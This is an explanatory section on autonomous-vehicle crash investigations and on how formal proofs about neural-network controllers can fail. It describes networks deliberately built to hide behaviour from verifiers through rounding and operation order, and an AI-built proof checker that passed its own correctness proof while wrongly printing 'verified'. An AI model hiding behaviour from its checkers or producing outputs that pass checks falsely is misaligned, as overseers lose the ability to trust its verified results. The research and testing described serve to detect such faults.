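Engineers could check the explanations and repairs in the last two sections by rerunning the same scene in a simulator. After a crash on a public road, investigators can't recreate the exact traffic, light and people, so they have to work from whatever the car and nearby cameras recorded. They reconstruct the scene, then calculate or simulate what would have happened if one thing had been different.

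In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) carries out some of the most detailed investigations of this kind. Each ends with a finding of *probable cause*, usually with a list of contributing factors. The NTSB makes safety recommendations but doesn't assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages.

### Tempe, 2018: detected but never understood

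On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table follows the car's log, as the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) presents it.

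| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Woman classified as | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and unknown object in turn | along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
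| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's path; alarm sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | operator turns the wheel |

When the system first detected the woman, the car was about 107 m away. With full braking, it could have stopped in about 21 m.

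The system didn't predict her path because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the classification changed, which left only the new class as a basis for prediction. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only after tracking someone consistently as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

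Once the system recognised the emergency, it held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay, called *action suppression*, because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently. The system could also brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If it couldn't prevent a collision within those limits, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

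We can estimate from the log how much each choice mattered in the last 1.2 seconds. The car was then about 22 m from the point of impact and already slowing slightly for a planned turn. If it had started to brake at once within both limits, it would have covered about 20 m before the braking reached 7 m/s², and would have hit the woman at roughly 30 mph instead of 39. Uber later raised the second limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only a little. Most of the lost time came earlier, when the system had detected the woman but predicted her path wrongly.

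### Simulated alternatives and the operator's phone

The NTSB collected three larger comparisons.

| Change | How it was assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's own emergency braking switched on | Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk | no collision in 17, impact below 10 mph in 3 |
| Uber's software from September 2018 | Uber simulated the crash | car brakes more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoids her |
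| Operator watching the road | NTSB used sight lines and braking tests | car stops in time if she brakes fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving a bend |

The car's built-in Volvo emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Volvo and Uber both had a stake in the results of their simulations, and Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors. A physical test gives the first row some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same car model at a motorised dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it. The second row is weaker evidence about safety in general, because Uber's engineers already knew about this crash when they changed the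 software.

The third row depends on what the operator was doing. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators noted unusual events. But the tablet's log shows no interaction at that time, and a video service's records show that her phone was streaming a television program throughout the trip. A camera facing her recorded her looking down six seconds before the impact and looking up about one second before it.

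### Why the probable cause names a company's decisions

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and doing too little to prevent *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also listed as contributing factors the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

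Under the but-for test, the software's faults were as much a cause of the death as the operator's distraction, since correcting either would probably have prevented it. But Uber was testing an unfinished system, expected it to make mistakes, and relied on the operator to catch them. The plan therefore allowed for this kind of software failure but not for an inattentive operator.

The reasons the plan failed involve people whom no controller specification mentions. Research on automation consistently finds that people are poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as the failures become rarer. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew from two operators to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. She had driven the route 73 times. Earlier on the night of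 the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

Uber also knew that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks. Its course for operators included dummies that did so, yet according to the NTSB, "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". An investigator who interviews both departments can discover that one is training people for a situation that the other's software leaves out, which can't be learned from a specification for the software.

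Naming these decisions also makes the finding more useful, because a replacement operator would be just as likely to lose concentration. After the crash, Uber went back to two people in each car, installed a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

### San Francisco, 2023: a collision and then a second injury

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco, and then a driverless car from the company Cruise hit her too. According to Dan Luu's notes on a law firm's investigation of the case, the Cruise car stopped after hitting her, then started moving again with her trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

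The impact and the dragging need separate explanations. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the car had accurately detected and tracked the woman before the human-driven car hit her. So the Tempe explanation, that the system never classified the pedestrian correctly, doesn't apply here.

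Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors the car made after the impact: it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of its body had hit her, and miscalculated its own position. Because of these errors, the car drove on and dragged her instead of making an emergency stop.

Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor scrape, when a stationary car could cause another crash, but it is very dangerous when a person is under the car. If the car had stayed where it first stopped, it would still have hit the pedestrian but would not have dragged them. An investigator who recorded the outcome only as "a Cruise car hit a pedestrian" would have no reason to look at what the car did after it stopped.

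### Waymo and stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that displays flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, robotaxis from Waymo began to stop for such buses and then drive past them before the signals were off. Waymo explained the fault in a recall notice, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety and can require recalls.)

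The cars had two rules that could conflict. One kept them stationary for a school bus, and the other made them move if they were blocking a priority vehicle, a category that includes school buses. Both rules had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. Then a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and the second rule then overrode the first.

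Waymo changed the software so that the second rule no longer took priority, and updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

A similar mistake in setting priorities may have contributed to another recall. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction near San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

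The school bus violations continued after the update. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

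This run violated the same requirement as the autumn runs, but the record shows that different events led to the violation. Correcting the priority of two rules can't prevent an assistant in another state from giving a wrong answer. Programming the car not to pass whenever its sensors and the assistant disagreed might have prevented the violation, but the car would then sometimes wait behind a bus that was only parked. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

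In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the software fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had counted came after Waymo said the fix was complete. This is compatible with a large fall in the rate of violations, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Waymo's first known violation of this kind was on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before the fix was complete, and NHTSA opened its query almost 51 weeks after the fix. If the rate had stayed constant throughout, about 86% of the violations would have come after the fix. The later violations do show that the fix left at least one way to violate the rule.

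### A child in Santa Monica and two different comparisons

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica after she ran into the road between stopped vehicles. She reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had been travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet outside a 15 mph zone.

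Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched the child. Waymo compared this with a simulated human driver. According to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Admits One of Their Robotaxi's Hit a Child in California*, a fully attentive driver would probably have hit her at about 14 mph.

That comparison changes only the driver's reactions, but we can change the speed instead. Over a given distance, the same braking reduces the *square* of the speed by the same amount, here 17² − 6² = 253. A car travelling at less than √253, or 15.9 mph, would have stopped before it reached her. The calculation uses Waymo's rounded figures, but it suggests that driving at the neighbouring zone's speed limit would have prevented the collision.

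Both comparisons can be correct. Waymo's shows that the car reacted well once the child appeared, while the second raises the question of whether the car should have been going more slowly beside a line of stopped cars near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating the second question, including whether the car showed appropriate caution given how close it was to the school (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

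### What the rules on recording and reporting leave out

The explanation of the Tempe crash depended on data that Uber gave investigators about what the sensors detected, how the driving system classified it and what actions it planned. The Volvo's ordinary electronics stored only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. Investigators could use that data to check the speeds in Uber's log, but it didn't show that Uber's system had classified the pedestrian as a bicycle.

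Carmakers don't always have such a log. The NTSB (2026) reported on two fatal crashes from 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, which still requires drivers to watch the road. In both, the car hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, and the records show no braking or steering by the driver or the system beforehand. The NTSB concluded that the drivers had relied too much on the system. It also found that no federal rule requires such systems to record data during a crash. In a statement carried by KVIA, Ford noted that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise".

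The missing data also affects crash reporting. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or partial automation, but a manufacturer whose cars record little data may never learn that a reportable crash happened.

Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash the day it happened and filed the required report five days later. The company writes the account itself, and the public sees a redacted version. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces that version, which omits the exact date and street names, so an outsider could not reconstruct the scene from it.

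The order covers crashes, so a robotaxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't have to appear in these reports. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason for opening the first school bus investigation. In the January incident, cameras on the bus recorded the cars that passed. Companies also don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, so incident rates are hard to calculate.

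Regulators can request more information once they open an investigation. In the school bus case, NHTSA requested information about software, hardware, data and related systems "on or off the vehicle". This wording matters because the decisive answer came from outside the vehicle, from an assistant in Michigan.

Investigators still need to receive the whole record. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, stating in part that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports Cruise's account that it tried to show regulators a 45-second video showing the dragging, but that a poor internet connection cut it short. Regulators could explain only the impact that morning. Smith (2024), a Stanford-affiliated legal scholar, points out that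 Cruise did mention the dragging in a later written report to NHTSA.

### Would a proof have covered these events?

None of the official reports mentions an attempt to prove these driving systems safe, so we can only ask what a typical proof would have included.

| Event | Requirement broken | Written for this situation? | What a proof would have had to allow for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | don't hit a pedestrian | no, the design left out jaywalking | people who cross anywhere, and changing classifications |
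| Cruise: impact | don't hit a pedestrian | not known | a person whom another car has just hit |
| Cruise: dragging | don't move with a person underneath | in part, as an emergency stop | wrong information about the collision |
| Waymo buses, autumn 2025 | stay stopped while the bus signals | yes, but another rule took priority | any prediction of what the bus will do |
| Waymo bus, January 2026 | the same | yes | a wrong answer from the remote assistant |
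| Santa Monica | don't hit a pedestrian | in part, through speed limits | a child running out from between stopped cars |

The autumn school bus fault is the best candidate for a proof because the requirement is clear and the fault lay in how two rules interacted. An engineer could leave the predictions unspecified, as an envelope proof does with the controller's choice, and check whether any prediction would make the car move while the stop arm is out. This proof would have failed even before the August release, when the cars were still behaving correctly.

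In the Tempe crash, the braking component held back as it was designed to, so verifying it against that design would have succeeded without revealing the danger. If the specification had covered the whole car and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, verification would probably have failed and produced a counterexample much like the real crash. But an engineer who thought to include jaywalkers in the specification could also have accounted for them in the software.

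Most of the specifications in earlier sections don't cover what a car does after a collision, so they miss the dragging. A car that hits someone violates "the gap is always above zero" at the moment of impact, whether it then stays still or drives on. To cover the second injury, an engineer has to add a requirement that begins at the collision, such as "after contact with a person, the car does not move until someone has checked underneath it". Proving that a car meets this requirement would take assumptions about how reliably it detects contact, which is where the Cruise car went wrong.

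When a company can't correct the controller quickly, it can reduce the set of situations in which the controller has to be safe. In April 2026, a Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo, as an interim measure, kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The tools that shrank an initial set until a proof succeeded did much the same thing, also without changing the controller.

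## Judging a claim that a controller has been verified

A supplier's claim that a controller has been formally verified means little until the reviewer has the answers to seven questions. The table gives those answers for the cruise-control benchmark, which CORA verified in 3.2 seconds.

| Question | Answer for the benchmark | Example outside the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Which property? | the gap is at least 10 m plus 1.4 s × own speed | the car reaches its set speed |
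| Which starting states? | gap 79 to 100 m, own speed 30 to 30.2 m/s, other car 32 to 32.2 m/s | own speed of 31 m/s |
| Which time span? | 5 s | the sixth second |
| Which model of the vehicle and of other people? | fixed equations, no disturbances, a car in front that gets one constant command | an emergency stop by the car in front |
| Which network file? | the published one, with five layers of 20 nodes | a retrained version |
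| Which tool? | CORA, with public code and settings | a fault in CORA |
| What happens when an assumption fails? | no answer | – |

A benchmark can do without an answer to the last question, but a vehicle can't.

Reviewers can easily forget to check that the vehicle runs the network that was verified. A proof doesn't apply to a retrained network, so a reviewer should compare the *hash* of the verified file (a short fingerprint calculated from its contents) with the hash of the file in the vehicle.

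The file is also only part of the controller. In the competition benchmark with a cart and a rotating weight, Sasaki and colleagues specify that the software subtracts 10 from one network's output and multiplies the outputs of the other two by 11. If the software in the vehicle scaled the output differently, the proof would apply to a different controller. The same is true if "brake" means something else in the vehicle, as it did in the highway simulator, or if the tool assumed continuous readings and the real controller takes one every tenth of a second.

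### When rounding changes the answer

Even a sound method can give a verdict that is false for the real vehicle. A real computer rounds the result of almost every calculation, but verifiers currently assume an ideal mathematical version of the network, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out.

Rounding can matter even for the braking car, which brakes at 62 m or less. If the distance is 62.000001 m, a computer that stores numbers in 32 bits rounds it to 62, so the car brakes. One that stores them in 64 bits keeps the difference, so the car holds its speed for another second. On the wet road, the first car stops 12 m short of the obstacle and the second hits it at about 8 m/s. On the dry road, both cars stop in time because the proof included a 2 m margin.

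Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that someone can deliberately make a network's accuracy depend on the precision of its arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, it equals 1. They built this sum into a network that recognises handwritten digits and used the result to switch between right and wrong answers. One version recognised 98.11% of the digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit, and another did the reverse.

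The order of addition can also change the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Software libraries set the order partly for speed, so it can depend on the hardware and on how many images the computer processes together. One network with a switch of this kind scored 0.11% when a graphics processor handled the images one at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten at once.

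Szász and colleagues gave their networks to eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. Every verifier missed the switch that depended on precision. Of the three switches that depended on order, all the verifiers caught the easiest and missed the hardest. None of the eight software and hardware set-ups the researchers tried triggered that hardest switch, but others could.

Nobody is likely to train such a switch by accident. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually tiny and matter only when the proof has almost no margin. They are a greater concern if the network comes from someone with a reason to hide something. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already warned that a verifier offers no guarantee against malicious networks unless it accounts for rounding.

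According to Szász and colleagues, bounds stay sound if the verifier uses exactly the same precision and order of operations as the computer that runs the controller, and that computer always calculates in the same way. Another option is to verify the code that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 code samples with known verdicts for testing tools that attempt this.

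### Faults in the verifier

A verifier can also be wrong about the ideal network because of a bug in its own code. Such bugs are hard to notice because a "verified" result looks correct as long as nobody finds a counterexample.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, planted counterexamples in 26 small networks by training them to give wrong answers at chosen points and right answers nearby, so that ordinary searches would miss the counterexamples. They kept the 206 counterexamples that strong searches failed to find, then ran the verifiers on those cases. Because each case had a known counterexample, any "verified" verdict was false.

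Three of the four tools gave false verdicts. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both wrongly reported all ten planted questions as verified on two networks that contain an average-pooling layer, which replaces each patch of an image with its average. The 2023 version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, gave 29 false verdicts on three other networks.

The fault in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a library that both tools use. The library assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap, and gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. A reviewer who checked one tool's result with the other would have got the same wrong answer. The library's developers have since fixed the fault, but the cause of Marabou's false verdicts remains unknown.

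Competitions don't always expose such faults. In 2023, Marabou reported "verified" for every question about a set of vision transformers, a type of image network, and no tool found a counterexample. The organisers later learned that Marabou's verdicts were unsound. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported "verified" for all 200 questions in this benchmark, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, did so for 123. ACT may well be right, but again no tool has found a counterexample to test its verdicts.

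Ladner and colleagues list the wrong results in the 2026 competition. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each. Vibecheck, the verifier written with an AI coding tool, had none. These totals include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor performance to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

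The organisers also changed their rules so that only an exact counterexample can overturn a proof. They used to accept a counterexample that violated a specification only within a small tolerance. Under that rule, if a network's output had to stay below 1.5 and its true maximum was 1.49999, one tool could prove the specification, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct.

### Proofs that a second program can check

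Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "verified" verdict can be checked only if the tool outputs its proof.

Take the two-node network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. If a tool reports that y never reaches 1.5, its proof can have two branches:

- If x is at least 0, then y − x = 0. But a violation needs y ≥ 1.5, and x is at most 1, so y − x would be at least 0.5.
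- If x is at most 0, then y + x = 0. But a violation needs y ≥ 1.5, and x is at least −1, so y + x would be at least 0.5.

Both branches end in a contradiction, so no violation exists. A checking program only has to confirm that the branches cover every case and that the sums are right. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the branches and sums, so the program can be far simpler than the verifier.

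Marabou can produce proofs of this kind, but its original checker rounds numbers and has not been proved correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses exact arithmetic, and proved that it accepts a proof only if no violation exists. On average, the new checker took more than four and a half times as long as Marabou's verification and original checking combined.

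Proofs can also be very large, because the verifier adds branches each time it splits a node. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report that only a handful of verifiers produce proofs. Their own tool writes them in a standard format that an independent program can check. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

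The checker needs testing too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build checkers for logic solvers and prove the checkers correct. In one test, a checker still passed its correctness proof after two of its exit commands were swapped, but it printed "verified" every time it rejected something. The proof must not have covered the step from the decision to the printed message.

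### Checking the assumptions on the road

A proof checker cannot check whether the road is wet. A monitor that compares the vehicle's motion with the model can detect weak brakes, but in the wet-road crash its warning would have come too late.

But if the car had braked hard earlier in the trip, it could have switched to the control envelope for 4 m/s², which allows it to hold speed for another second only if it has at least 70 m left. It would then have braked at 62.1 m and stopped in time.

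Assumptions about other people are harder to check in advance. In the RSS example with two cars at 30 m/s, a 64 m gap is enough if the car in front never brakes harder than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car needs 75 m. A monitor can detect the harder braking, but by then the rear car is 11 m too close.

The monitor's own code can contain faults or rounding errors. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* describes VeriPhy, which turns a proved envelope into monitoring code whose arithmetic is proved correct. The reviewer still has to ask what the vehicle does after an alarm and whether that response is safe when the original assumptions no longer hold.

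### What standards and regulators ask for

Most safety standards for automated vehicles call for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A proof can be part of that evidence, alongside tests and operating records.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for an argument of this kind. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues) reports that it and two related ISO/IEC documents recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. The documents also suggest that a safety engineer set the requirement, a control engineer turn it into concrete limits, and a specialist translate those limits into logic. A reviewer can ask for all three versions of the specification and compare them. By contrast, IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, doesn't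 consider neural networks.

UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case but lets the company choose the methods.

In the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for *learning assurance*, which means documented evidence about the data, the training and the finished network. Formal methods can supply some of this evidence, and EASA studied them with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in 2023. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

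The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, scheduled for adoption in June 2026, requires evidence from a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, tests on tracks and public roads, and reports on how the vehicles perform in service.

None of these four documents requires a mathematical proof of the whole vehicle for approval, so a supplier with no proof may still satisfy all four. A proof on its own is only one part of the safety case.

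### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want proofs to play a much larger part. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers of powerful AI systems supply a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects on it, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The braking car's proof has the same structure, with the plant as the model. The proposal also allows weaker guarantees, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The British research agency ARIA funds work on the idea under the name Safeguarded AI, and one of its grants supported part of the work on the Imandra proof checker.

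Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things, and that at best we can get guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. The racing car that hit a wall in all ten runs despite having a valid proof supports his argument, because no theorem could have shown that the hallway had no reflective surfaces.

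Supporters of the proposal reply that a model can be cautious without being exact, by giving a range for each uncertain quantity. The proof then holds as long as the real values stay within those ranges. Engineers already work this way. For example, a braking proof for any deceleration above 3.5 m/s² covers dry roads, wet roads and some wear. Monitors can raise an alarm when a quantity leaves its range.

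Using ranges is a good answer to the demand for an exact model. But someone still has to show by measurement that the ranges are wide enough, and very wide ranges can make a system useless. For example, a car designed for the worst possible behavior from other drivers could hardly drive at all.

AI has since made it easier to produce the tools for such proofs, as Vibecheck and the agents in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* show. That removes one practical obstacle to the proposal, but Dickson's objection still applies, because a better verifier can't detect what is missing from the model it is given.

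The objection is much weaker for some systems than for others. A braking model has a few quantities, and engineers can measure each one on a test track. It is far harder to put trustworthy ranges on what a camera might show or what a pedestrian might do. For a general-purpose AI system that acts through people and other software, it is hard even to say which quantities the model should contain.
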